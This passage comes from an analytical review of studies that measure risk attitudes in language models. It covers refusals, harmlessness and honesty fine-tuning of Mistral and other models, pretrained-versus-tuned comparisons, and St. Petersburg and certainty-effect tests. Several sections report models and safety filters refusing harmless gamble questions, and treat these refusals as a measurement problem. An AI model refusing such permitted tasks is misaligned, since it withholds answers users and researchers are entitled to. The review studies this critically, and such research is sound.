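The refusals came with a safety filter code but no reason, so it is unclear what the filter reacted to. If it blocked the prompt before the model had chosen anything, the refusals carry no information about the model's preference. If it blocked a reply the model was already writing, it may have removed one kind of choice more often than the other, which would make the remaining answers a biased sample. The published rates can't show which happened.

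In their introduction, Mikaelson and colleagues cite Opus 5.5's refusals as evidence of "more extreme risk aversion" than Opus 5. Their data don't support that description. In the condition with 100% refusals, the model made no choices from which to infer an attitude to risk, and in the condition with 69% refusals, a certainty equivalent could lie anywhere on the ladder of sure amounts. The bare gambles may be more informative, because the model answered at least two-thirds of calls in every combination. If the refusals were spread evenly over the sure amounts and the model switched sharply between the gamble and the sure amount, its certainty equivalents there could still be estimated closely.

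The order effect also makes the remaining answers harder to use. The benchmark shows each question equally often in both orders so that any position bias cancels out. With 100 calls in each order, the autonomy vignette would yield 99 answers with the sure option first and 11 with the gamble first. Nine-tenths of the answers would come from one order, so the bias would no longer cancel out. An experimenter would have to estimate each order separately and then average the two estimates.

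Someone who sent these questions to Opus 5.5 would often have received no decision. The refusals do not show that alignment tuning made the model unwilling to gamble, because they could have come from a separate filter, which a developer can add or adjust without retraining the model. The benchmark's finding that newer models are closer to risk-neutral applies only to the models that answered.

### Categories, averages and extra trials

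Ouyang and colleagues handled missing answers differently from task to task. On the self-description question, they left refusals, which they call "denials", out of the percentages. This separates refusals from cautious answers, but the percentages don't show how often a model answered. For example, Claude 3 Opus called itself risk-averse in 95.45% of its answers, which could be 21 out of 22 or 84 out of 88. The researchers give the raw counts in an appendix.

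They attribute refusals to ethical alignment, but their own tuning experiment complicates that explanation. Mistral 7B, a small open model they chose partly because it had few ethical constraints, declined to answer this question 11 times in 100 before tuning and never after they tuned it for harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty or all three. On other tasks, they found some tuned models less likely to name a specific level of risk, so tuning doesn't consistently raise or lower refusals.

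To make up for those missing values, the researchers raised the number of trials from 100 to 500. Extra trials reduce random error, but they don't correct any bias that arises if the refused calls differ from the answered ones. If a model refuses 40% of 500 calls, 200 choices are unknown, and the possible gambling rates still span 40 percentage points.

In the task where models bet part of $10, Ouyang and colleagues replaced each refusal with the model's average bet. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 calls, with an average bet of $5 and a standard deviation of $3. Filling in the other 40 with $5 leaves the average unchanged but lowers the standard deviation to about $2.32. If the experimenter treats all 100 values as real answers, the standard error falls from $0.39 to $0.23, and the estimate looks much more precise than it is. Refusals were rare in this task, so the distortion was probably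 small, but it would matter in a comparison where one model refused often.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested business forecasts. Models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending, on a scale from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The reply "no information is provided" scored 0, the same as a forecast of no change. The original Mistral model averaged 0.124, and the version tuned for all three qualities averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the lower score as excessive caution, but a model that reported no information for most passages would also average close to 0. Reporting how often each model gave that reply would show whether the forecasts were cautious or missing.

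There is only weak evidence for treating a refusal as a cautious choice. Ouyang and colleagues compared models' denials on the self-description question with their behaviour in four other tasks. Models with a higher number of denials were significantly less willing to take risks in only one task, the split between a stock fund and a bond. When they measured denials as a share of replies, the link was not significant in any of the four.

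### Which models remain after exclusions

Even a low rate of missing answers can exclude much of the data from an analysis. In Hung's study, only 5.3% of the 3,000 combinations of model, question format, outcome and repetition could not be scored. But three of the eight models had missing scores, and the main analysis required a complete set from each model. It therefore dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama, which left 62.5% of the combinations. All eight models had passed a preliminary screen by engaging with at least half of its 50 questions.

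The question format also mattered. Models gave usable answers to 71.9% of questions that asked for a rate of exchange between outcomes and 92.3% of those that used a scale described in words, so a refusal rate from one format is a poor guide to the rate in another. Before concluding that a tuned model avoids gambles, researchers should ask about the same gamble in at least two formats and report the refusals for each.

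### Making refusal one of the options

Some researchers let models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models facing moral dilemmas could answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing an action. The paper excluded both replies from its rankings and reported their frequency separately. This makes hedging easy to count, though offering the options may also encourage it. With gambles, "Equal" answers should be kept in the analysis because they show the model's attitude to risk. A model that answers "Equal" when offered a sure 10 tokens or a coin flip for 20 is exactly risk-neutral, since its certainty equivalent for the flip is 10 tokens, the same as the flip's expected value.

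Refusal can also have a payoff of its own. The prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives the model a multiple-choice question and states the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has the higher expected score when

p × (points if correct) + (1 − p) × (points if wrong) > points for refusing.

Suppose a refusal scores 0, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −8. A risk-neutral model should then answer only if its probability p of being correct exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. If a correct answer instead scores 8 and a wrong one −1, the threshold is about 11%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so under this second scoring the model should never refuse a four-option question. Here a refusal gives a certain score of 0, and the experimenter can judge whether it was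 too cautious. That judgment depends on knowing p, which the model has to estimate itself, whereas an ordinary gamble states the odds. The prompt also tells the model to score as high as possible, so a needless refusal may be a failure to follow instructions.

The same idea would work on the token ladder, where an experimenter could add a third option, to decline and receive nothing. Anyone who wants tokens should prefer a sure 8 to nothing, however much they dislike risk. A model that still declined would be refusing the task itself, and the experimenter would no longer mistake its refusals for a preference for the sure amount.

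## Testing whether harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty training causes risk aversion

In the December 2025 version of their study, Ouyang and colleagues measured five models' attitudes to risk before and after training them for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They conclude that this training makes models more cautious, and that the caution carries over into economic forecasts. Their results show that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's answers about risk, but the evidence that the ethical content of the training caused the change is much weaker.

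### Safety rankings and caution in 50 models

The researchers first gave 50 models five tasks: the self-description question, the 0 to 10 scale, the $10 investment, the six-option menu, and the split between a stock fund and a bond. The models differed widely. In the $10 investment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested $9.56 on average, while two of Google's small Gemma models invested nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues describe each model as having a stable "risk persona". The best evidence for this comes from changing only the stakes. When they multiplied the money in the fund-and-bond task by 100, the models' original ranking explained 95% of the variation in their new ranking. It explained 51% in the $10 investment task and 45% in the menu task.

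Models were less consistent from one task to another. Gemini 1.5 Pro called itself risk-averse every time and always chose the second-safest gamble, but it rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10. Zephyr 7B called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers but gave the highest willingness rating of all 50 models, 8.11.

The researchers then compared the models' caution with their ranks on a safety leaderboard published by the company Enkrypt AI. For each place that a model ranked higher in risk-taking, it ranked on average 0.46 places lower in safety, both on the 0 to 10 scale and in the fund-and-bond task. The fitted line accounted for only 9.1% of the variation in safety rank on the 0 to 10 scale (an R-squared of 0.091) and 8.4% in the fund-and-bond task (0.084). The first figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level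 if the leaderboard covered all 50 models, but not if it covered only 30.

A stronger correlation still wouldn't show that safety training causes caution, because models from different developers also differ in size, age and training data. Ouyang and colleagues give OpenAI's models as an example, describing GPT-4 Turbo as both safer and more risk-averse than the older GPT-3.5, but their own survey results are mixed. GPT-4 Turbo was more cautious on the 0 to 10 scale, the menu and the fund-and-bond task. But it bet more of the $10 ($4.87, against $3.86 for GPT-3.5), and it always called itself risk-neutral, while GPT-3.5 called itself risk-averse in 79% of its answers.

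### Fine-tuning on 178 examples

The researchers used questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Of these questions, 58 were about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, and each had a good answer and a bad one. If a user asks how to make a dangerous bomb, for example, the good answer declines to help and the bad one gives instructions. The researchers used the good answers for supervised fine-tuning.

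They concentrated on Mistral 7B because its few ethical constraints left the most room for change. They tuned three versions, one each on the harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty questions, and a fourth on all three sets. On test questions, the untuned model scored 56% for harmlessness, 50% for helpfulness and 47% for honesty. The version tuned on all three sets scored 100%, 95% and 100%.

The table shows the average results on four of the risk tasks. Higher numbers mean more risk-taking.

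| Task | Untuned | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Menu choice (1 to 6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stock fund score (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Ouyang and colleagues give the untuned model's menu score as 4.05 in their text, but their results table lists it as 4.50. The score of 4.05 belongs to the Harmless version.

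The fully tuned version of Mistral took less risk on every task. With 100 answers per task, the drops are too large to be random variation, and both versions are the same model, before and after tuning, so the fine-tuning changed Mistral's answers.

On the self-description question, all 100 answers from each of the four tuned versions were risk-averse. The baseline for comparison is unclear because the two reported sets of results for the untuned model differ. In the survey results, 54% of its answers were risk-neutral and 4% were risk-loving. In the experiment's results, 61% were risk-loving and none were risk-neutral. The researchers may have swapped the two labels in one of the tables.

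The fully tuned version's choices also don't fit a single degree of caution. If winnings come on top of the stake, its $1.05 bet implies a power utility exponent of about 0.4. A chooser with that exponent would take option D on the menu, but this version took the safer option B every time. A chooser with power utility would bet the same share of a larger sum, but this version bet nothing when it had $100 or $1,000. Those zeros may not show caution, because a risk-neutral chooser would bet nothing under the other reading of the payout.

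### Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty compared

If models learn caution by refusing harmful requests and then apply it to gambles, harmlessness examples should have the largest effect. The investment task partly supports this idea. With $1,000 to invest, the untuned model bet $587, the Helpful version $569, the Honest version $539 and the Harmless version $321. With $10, however, the Honest version's bet fell almost as far as the Harmless version's.

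The menu results suggest the opposite. The Harmless version's average choice barely changed, while the Helpful and Honest versions switched to option B every time. On the fund-and-bond task, those two versions took more risk than the untuned model. The Helpful version also rated itself more willing to take risks, although it had called itself risk-averse in all 100 answers to the self-description question.

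Ouyang and colleagues considered whether the word "risk" in the training examples could have caused the shift. They reply that the word appears in some harmlessness questions but in none of the helpfulness or honesty questions, and that all three kinds of training still made the model risk-averse. This is convincing for the self-description question, the $10 investment and the menu, but not for the fund-and-bond task, where two of the three kinds of training had the opposite effect. It also suggests that training on examples unrelated to ethics might have the same effect, since examples unrelated to risk were enough to change the model's menu choice from about 4.5 to 2.

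The fully tuned version changed most, but it also had about three times as many training examples as each of the others. Its extra caution could come from combining the three qualities or from more training. A version tuned on 178 harmlessness examples would help separate these explanations.

### The estimate from five models

The study's main estimate is that a 10% increase in "ethicality" reduces a model's appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. To obtain it, the researchers also tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on all three sets of questions. They then fitted the line

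ΔR = α + β × ΔE,

where ΔE is the change in a model's score on the ethics questions and ΔR is the change in its risk-taking on one task. The slope β shows how much further risk-taking falls in models whose ethics scores rise more. The constant α absorbs any change that all five models share.

For the $10 investment, the slope was −0.0807, so a model whose ethics score rose by 10 percentage points bet about $0.81 less. The same rise was associated with falls of 0.45 points on the 0 to 10 scale, 0.26 points in the fund-and-bond task, and about half a step on the menu. Dividing these falls by 10 gives the published range of 2% to 8%, but the menu has only five steps from A to F, so half a step is about 10% of its range.

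The table shows each model's average score across the three kinds of ethics question.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 90% | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 90% | +37 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 98% | +47 |

Ouyang and colleagues collected up to 500 answers per model on each task, or up to 2,500 across the five models. More answers make each model's average more precise, but the slope still depends on only five averages. The researchers partly allow for this by clustering their standard errors by model, which treats answers from the same model as related. With only five clusters, standard errors calculated this way tend to be too small, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Mistral also has a large influence on the slope,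 because it had the biggest gain in ethics score and one of the biggest falls in risk-taking. Recalculating the slope without each model in turn would show how much the result depends on any one of them.

The ethics score may also measure how well a model handles the test's format. Each question offers two answers, so a model that picked at random would score about 50%, and Mistral and Llama both started close to that. But Meta had already trained Llama to be a safe assistant, and Ouyang and colleagues describe its ethical constraints as non-trivial. Llama's starting score of 53% could therefore mean that it struggled with the format, perhaps by favouring whichever answer came first. If so, part of its 37-point gain came from learning how to answer such questions.

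Large gains are also hard to compare with small ones. GPT-4o already gave most of the desired answers, so the training had little to correct, whereas it had to change about half of Mistral's answers. Mistral's greater caution could therefore reflect how much the training changed the model overall, regardless of what the examples were about.

Ouyang and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's small change is consistent with their finding, because the model had little room to improve and they expect OpenAI's safeguards to make it resist outside changes. They predict that OpenAI could change the model's risk attitude by altering its ethical training internally, and that a less ethical version would be more risk-loving. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them.

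### Starting models and training method

All five models had been trained as assistants before the experiment. Ouyang and colleagues call the untuned Mistral a "base model", which usually means a pretrained model, but they used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had already received instruction tuning. The experiment therefore measures how extra training changes an existing assistant, and doesn't show how cautious the models were before assistant training. That would require comparing the stages of a developer's own training, an area that Wang and colleagues described in 2025 as underexplored.

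The training method also limits the conclusion, because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF or DPO. The researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of RLHF and was highly effective by itself, and the ethics scores support the claim that it was effective. But preference training works differently, so its effect on risk attitudes could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

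### Abilities before and after tuning

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can damage a model's other abilities, and a damaged model might give low numbers for reasons unrelated to caution. Ouyang and colleagues checked for such damage with 13 kinds of ability test. They emphasise that scores on IQ questions stayed stable, with Mistral going from 29% to 25% and GPT-4o from 83% to 79%. These percentages fit a test of only 24 questions, with each model getting one fewer right after fine-tuning.

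Across all the tests, Mistral's scores fell on eight, rose on three and stayed the same on two. Its score for identifying whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative fell from 70% to 17%. The researchers acknowledge this as an exception and suggest it may have added to the model's pessimism. They don't discuss the falls from 33% to 10% on riddles and from 30% to 0% on questions about self-awareness.

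The scoring method could also hide a drop in reliability. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers counted the question as correct if at least one answer was right. A model with an 80% chance of being right each time would pass almost every question, and one with a 40% chance would still pass 92%. The risk tasks average all of a model's answers, so a drop in reliability could change their results even when the ability scores look stable.

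The method also favors varied answers. A model that guesses at random between "positive" and "negative" will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, while a model that always gives the same label will fail whenever that label is wrong. Mistral's lower sentiment score could mean it became worse at judging sentiment or began repeating one answer. Repetition would fit its menu choices, since three of the four tuned versions picked B every time.

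Sentiment scores didn't fall in the same way for the other four models. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each lost four points, Llama was unchanged and Qwen gained 22. Losing this ability could explain part of Mistral's shift towards caution, but it can't explain a shift in the other four.

### Instructions to take or avoid risks

The researchers next tested whether a prompt could reverse the caution. They told each version of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and repeated the tasks. Each cell in the table gives the average results under those three instructions, in that order.

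| Version | Bet out of $10 | Menu choice (1 to 6) | Stock fund score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8.76 / 7.16 / 1.78 | 5.37 / 3.79 / 3.01 | 7.23 / 4.32 / 3.56 |
| Harmless | 9.00 / 4.39 / 0.10 | 5.37 / 4.31 / 1.00 | 7.12 / 5.64 / 3.54 |
| Helpful | 8.62 / 6.85 / 3.92 | 2.06 / 2.00 / 2.00 | 8.70 / 7.19 / 4.53 |
| Honest | 4.01 / 4.10 / 4.33 | 2.00 / 2.00 / 2.00 | 7.30 / 6.56 / 4.27 |
| All three | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 / 2.00 | 3.92 / 3.43 / 3.61 |

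The Harmless version is a clear exception to Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that instructions cannot easily override. It bet $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse, following the instructions more closely than the untuned model did. A one-sentence prompt was therefore enough to remove any caution that harmlessness training had produced in this model.

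In the $10 investment, the fully tuned version bet nothing under all three instructions. This could reflect either strong caution or a failure to respond to the instructions. The risk-averse instruction helps to distinguish the two, because a cautious model that follows instructions should become even more cautious when told to. The model could not bet less than zero in the investment task, but on the menu it could have moved from option B to the safer option A. The Harmless version moved to A every time, while the fully tuned version stayed at B. In the fund-and-bond task, it even put slightly more into the fund when told to be risk-averse (3.61) than when told to be risk-neutral (3.43).

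The fully tuned and Honest versions could still describe the assigned attitude but often failed to apply it to a gamble. On the 0 to 10 willingness scale, the fully tuned version rated itself 6.22, 5.00 and 4.08 under the three instructions, which is the right order. The Honest version rated itself 9.87 when told to be risk-loving, yet chose B on the menu and bet only $4.01.

The most likely explanation is that tuning made the model give the same answer to some questions whatever the instruction. Always answering B looks cautious when the model is told to seek risk, but too bold when it is told to avoid risk. Researchers could test this by reversing the menu, so that B becomes the second-riskiest gamble. A risk-averse model would then switch to E, while a model that had learned to answer "B" would still choose B.

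### The missing control

These results don't show whether ethical examples have a special effect or whether any small fine-tuning set would do the same. The obvious control is to tune the same models, with the same training settings, on 178 neutral question-and-answer pairs on topics such as cooking or geography, with answers of similar length. Ouyang and colleagues report no such control. They call their method "differences-in-differences", which normally compares a treated group with an untreated one, but all five of their models received the ethical training.

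The ability tests are only a partial substitute for testing a neutrally trained model. They suggest that tuning left many skills roughly intact, but they don't show how neutral training would affect choices between gambles. The Helpful and Honest versions are a closer substitute because their training examples had nothing to do with risk. Their mixed results give no reason to assume that neutral training would have no effect.

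Tuning a model to imitate the 178 bad answers in the training data could provide another test. If ethical training causes caution, this should make the model bolder, as the researchers predict for less ethical models. If training on the good answers and training on the bad answers both made the model choose B, the cause would more likely be fine-tuning in general. Training several copies on each set would also show how much the result varies between training runs, which can't be measured by questioning a single tuned model repeatedly.

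### Forecasts of company investment

To look for economic consequences, Ouyang and colleagues gave the earnings-call forecasting task to all five versions of Mistral. The calls came from S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2019. The researchers averaged each version's predictions of capital spending for each call, giving 9,348 scores per version on a scale from −1 to 1.

They then tested whether the scores predicted actual capital spending two quarters later, allowing for the company's current spending, size, cash flow and other characteristics. A larger coefficient in the table means a given difference in score goes with a larger difference in later spending. A t-statistic above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. The last column multiplies the coefficient by the standard deviation to make the versions easier to compare.

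| Version | Average score | Standard deviation | Coefficient | t-statistic | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.452 | 3.94 | 0.020 |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.403 | 4.18 | 0.021 |
| Honest | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.535 | 2.80 | 0.014 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.297 | 1.10 | 0.004 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that moderate alignment improves forecasts but too much ruins them. Scores from the three versions with one kind of training did predict spending better than the untuned model's scores. The coefficients exaggerate the improvement, because the tuned versions' scores vary much less. The Harmless and Helpful versions' coefficients were seven times the untuned model's, but the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in score was nearly three times as large. The practical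 gain was also small. The full statistical model explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version's scores it included, so the other variables accounted for almost all of its explanatory power.

The evidence that full tuning ruined the forecasts is less certain. The coefficient for that version isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.83, which includes the estimates for all the other versions. At least half of its scores were exactly zero, so there was little variation from which to estimate the coefficient. Some of those zeros may be missing answers rather than forecasts.

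The fully tuned version's scores predicted spending better when the call contained more words from a list of 50 related to ethics, but the Honest version showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that ethically trained models are better at picking up ethical signals, which may relate to a company's risks. However, the list includes "correct", "proper" and "respected", which people often use on business calls without discussing ethics.

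The researchers also warn that highly aligned models could lead companies to invest too little. But a low average score doesn't show that a forecast is too pessimistic, because the untuned model's higher average could have been too optimistic. Finding out would require comparing the predicted changes with the changes companies actually made. The test described above instead measures whether companies with higher scores went on to spend more, and the less optimistic single-topic versions did better on it.

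In a further check on 500 transcripts, Ouyang and colleagues told all five untuned models and their fully tuned versions to act as outside investors or as company managers. In both roles, the untuned models gave positive scores and the tuned versions gave scores near zero. The researchers take this as evidence that alignment changes how models process risk. However, risk aversion is a preference between outcomes, not a belief about them, so it should not change a forecast of what a company will do. A risk-averse analyst and a risk-neutral one who read the same transcript should make the same prediction, even if they would then invest different amounts.

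## Comparing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions

The 178-example experiment by Ouyang and colleagues started from models that were already assistants. Some developers publish both a pretrained model and the assistant they built from it, which lets researchers test the effect of the original assistant training more directly. The two models have the same size and pretraining, so tuning is the main difference between them.

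### Differences that remain within a pair

The chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, complicates the comparison. If an experimenter uses it only for the tuned version, a difference in choices could come from the format rather than the tuning. If both versions get the same format, it is unfamiliar to at least one of them. The safest design tests both versions with and without the template, as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did for two-player games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*.

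Pretrained models are also less likely to give an answer. Shapira and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". Pretrained models assigned them about 90% when the prompt ended inside a structured data entry that lacked only the decision, but less than 10% when the prompt had a looser ending, such as "Answer:". Preferences calculated from so little probability are unreliable, so the researchers dropped any pair of models in which either averaged less than 80%.

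The two versions can also differ by chance. If two identical models each answer a question 100 times, with a 50% chance of gambling each time, the difference between their gambling rates has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Randomness in training can also affect the results. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned the same pretrained models on the same data three times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. For some biases, one run scored near zero and another much higher. Developers usually publish one tuned version, so comparing it with the pretrained model can't show whether another training run would have given a different result.

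### Utility functions before and after tuning

Wang and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They also included a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and a Llama-based model derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

The researchers generated two sets of 10,000 questions. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $500 and otherwise $200, or a 30% chance of $1,000 and otherwise $50. In one set the two lotteries had equal expected values, and in the other the expected values could differ.

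Wang and colleagues looked for a utility function that could explain the choices. They tried ten kinds, including power functions and prospect theory's value function, each combined with a logistic choice rule. They estimated the parameters with Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and favour those that make the observed choices likely. They then checked how many choices on new questions each fitted function predicted. The table shows the best result for each model when expected values could differ.

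| Model | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | Power utility (CRRA) | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Power utility (CRRA) | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Expo-power | 60.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models fit standard utility functions better than pretrained and RLHF-trained models do. The claim about RLHF has little support, because they don't identify any of the six models as the RLHF version. The poor fits came from the pretrained, mathematics and reasoning models. The tuned Qwen model fitted fairly well, and they themselves write that its training aimed to align it with human preferences.

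The improvement for Qwen is also uncertain. The full results list seven utility functions, and for six of them the pretrained and tuned versions have identical scores to two decimal places. When expected values were equal, the best-fitting function predicted 68.56% of choices for both versions. Two models that chose differently would be very unlikely to have so many identical scores, so the table probably contains a copying error.

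For Llama the gain is much larger, but it depends on one function. The Epstein–Zin function predicted 93.9% of the tuned version's choices, while each of the other six in the table predicted about 56% or less. Economists designed the Epstein–Zin function for decisions over time, but the form used here ranks single lotteries by their certainty equivalents under power utility, so its fitted curvature can still describe a risk attitude.

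An even chance of $100 or $200 has an expected value of $150. With the average fitted curvature, the pretrained Llama's certainty equivalent for this gamble is about $142, or 95% of expected value, and the tuned version's is about $123, or 82%. The pretrained estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 94% interval (about $134 to $150) is above the tuned version's estimate. Qwen's certainty equivalent is about $144 before tuning and $145 after. Tuning therefore seems to have made Llama more cautious and left Qwen almost unchanged. However, the starting assumptions for these two functions excluded risk-seeking values, so a model that preferred risk could have appeared close to neutral.

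The tuned models' choices may also be easier to predict because they are less random. If a model has only a 70% chance of picking the lottery it values more on each question, even its exact utility function can predict only 70% of its choices. Asking each question several times would show how much of the pretrained models' poor fit came from randomness. Wang and colleagues also used different prompts for tuned and untuned models, and dropped a question if five attempts produced no usable answer. Both decisions could have affected the comparison.

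### Bids in the St. Petersburg game

A game with an infinite expected value provides another test of caution. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + …  
= $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞.

A risk-neutral player should therefore pay any price to enter, yet people usually offer only a small amount. A curved utility function can explain this. If we ignore the player's other wealth, a power utility function with an exponent of 0.5 gives a certainty equivalent of about $5.83, and an exponent of 0.9 gives about $19. Even a risk-neutral player may bid low if they believe that nobody could pay out more than 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million), because the expected value is then only $21.

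Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. They repeated the question at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, 25 models gave finite bids, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 gave finite bids, with a median of $10.

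To test whether these bids came from human-like caution, the researchers changed the game in four ways. Earlier research suggested that people would bid less if the game had a maximum length, and more if they could play repeatedly, owned more money or had a better-paid job. It also suggested that their bids would stay below mathematical limits such as the full expected value or all the money they had. The table shows how many of the 28 models bid those limits instead.

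| Change to the game | Limit | Models at temperature 0 | Models at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 flips | Expected value of $21 | 25 | 26 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 in total | $100 per play, the most the player can afford | 15 | 13 |
| Player has $100 or $10,000 | All the player's money | 13 | 13 |
| Player has a low-, middle- or high-income job | Infinite or similarly extreme bid | 0 | 0 |

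The job descriptions produced no extreme bids, but only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7 raised their bids with each better-paid job. Across all four changes, responses matched the expected human pattern in 13 of 112 cases at temperature 0 and 17 at 0.7. Huang and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier studies and didn't test people on the same prompts, so the comparison with humans is approximate.

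The models' bids on the 20-flip game are inconsistent, which can be shown without human data. The original game pays the same as the shortened version if heads appears within 20 flips and more if it doesn't, so nobody should pay more for the shortened version. At temperature 0.7, at least half of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the original, but 26 bid $21 or more for the shortened version. At least 12 models therefore offered more for the worse game, and no single risk attitude explains both of their bids. The models probably calculated the expected value when it was finite and gave a conventional small number when it wasn't.

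To measure the effect of instruction tuning, Huang and colleagues compared three pairs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They excluded nine other matched pairs, including Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, for failing to calculate the game's expected value. They tested each remaining pair on eight versions of the game, each with and without the instruction "Imagine you are a human", giving 48 comparisons.

| Temperature | Tuned version bid less | Same bid | Tuned version bid more |
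|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 10 |

These results lean towards caution, and the tuned version never bid more in the original game. But the 48 comparisons come from only three pairs, so they are not independent. One pair may not include a pretrained model, because the version presented as pretrained is called Qwen3-30B-A3B, without the "Base" suffix that the other two pretrained versions have. In Shapira and colleagues' list of models, Qwen3 names without that suffix belong to tuned versions.

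The lower bids also didn't consistently follow the human pattern. After tuning, the number of human-like responses rose from 2 to 5 of 42 at temperature 0 but fell from 3 to 1 at 0.7. Tuning led to fewer responses at mathematical limits at both temperatures, but mostly replaced them with finite bids that still didn't change as people's would.

### The certainty effect and pretraining

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), suggested that tuning creates human biases. It tested the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to guaranteed outcomes. One question offered a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Another kept the prizes but divided both probabilities by four, to 20% and 25%. Under expected utility theory, a chooser should prefer the same prize in both questions.

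The bias score is the share of answers in which the model chooses the $3,000 option when that option is certain, minus the share when it isn't. A positive score matches the human bias. The table also includes the result for OLMo, an open model, from the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues.

| Model family | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 (text-davinci-002), 0.67 (text-davinci-003) |
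| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.00 | −0.13 |

The second tuned GPT-3 model had received reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning, so its higher score could come from preference training. But OpenAI hasn't published all the differences between these models, and the rise for T5 wasn't statistically significant.

The score also measures inconsistency rather than caution. A model would score 0 if it always chose the $3,000 option, always went by expected value, or ignored the payoffs and always picked the last option. The pretrained GPT-3 almost always picked the last option in a separate test about choosing products, so its 0 on the certainty effect may not mean that it weighed the gambles consistently.

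The Mistral results raise the same doubt. In the 2023 study, showing the pretrained model a few unrelated questions with answers, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, raised its certainty-effect score from 0.03 to 0.31. The examples didn't involve gambles, so they probably revealed a bias the model already had. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low with examples, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain every difference.

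Two years later, Itzhak and colleagues tested where such biases come from. They tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on both their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. The scores grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more. On a measure of how clearly groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

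Both values are low, so many differences remained within each group. Still, most OLMo versions kept a negative certainty effect and most T5 versions a positive one, whichever tuning data the researchers used. The grouping also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. This is good evidence that the same tuning data can have different effects on different pretrained models. It doesn't show what in pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. The experiment also didn't vary preference training.

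### Predicting people's choices

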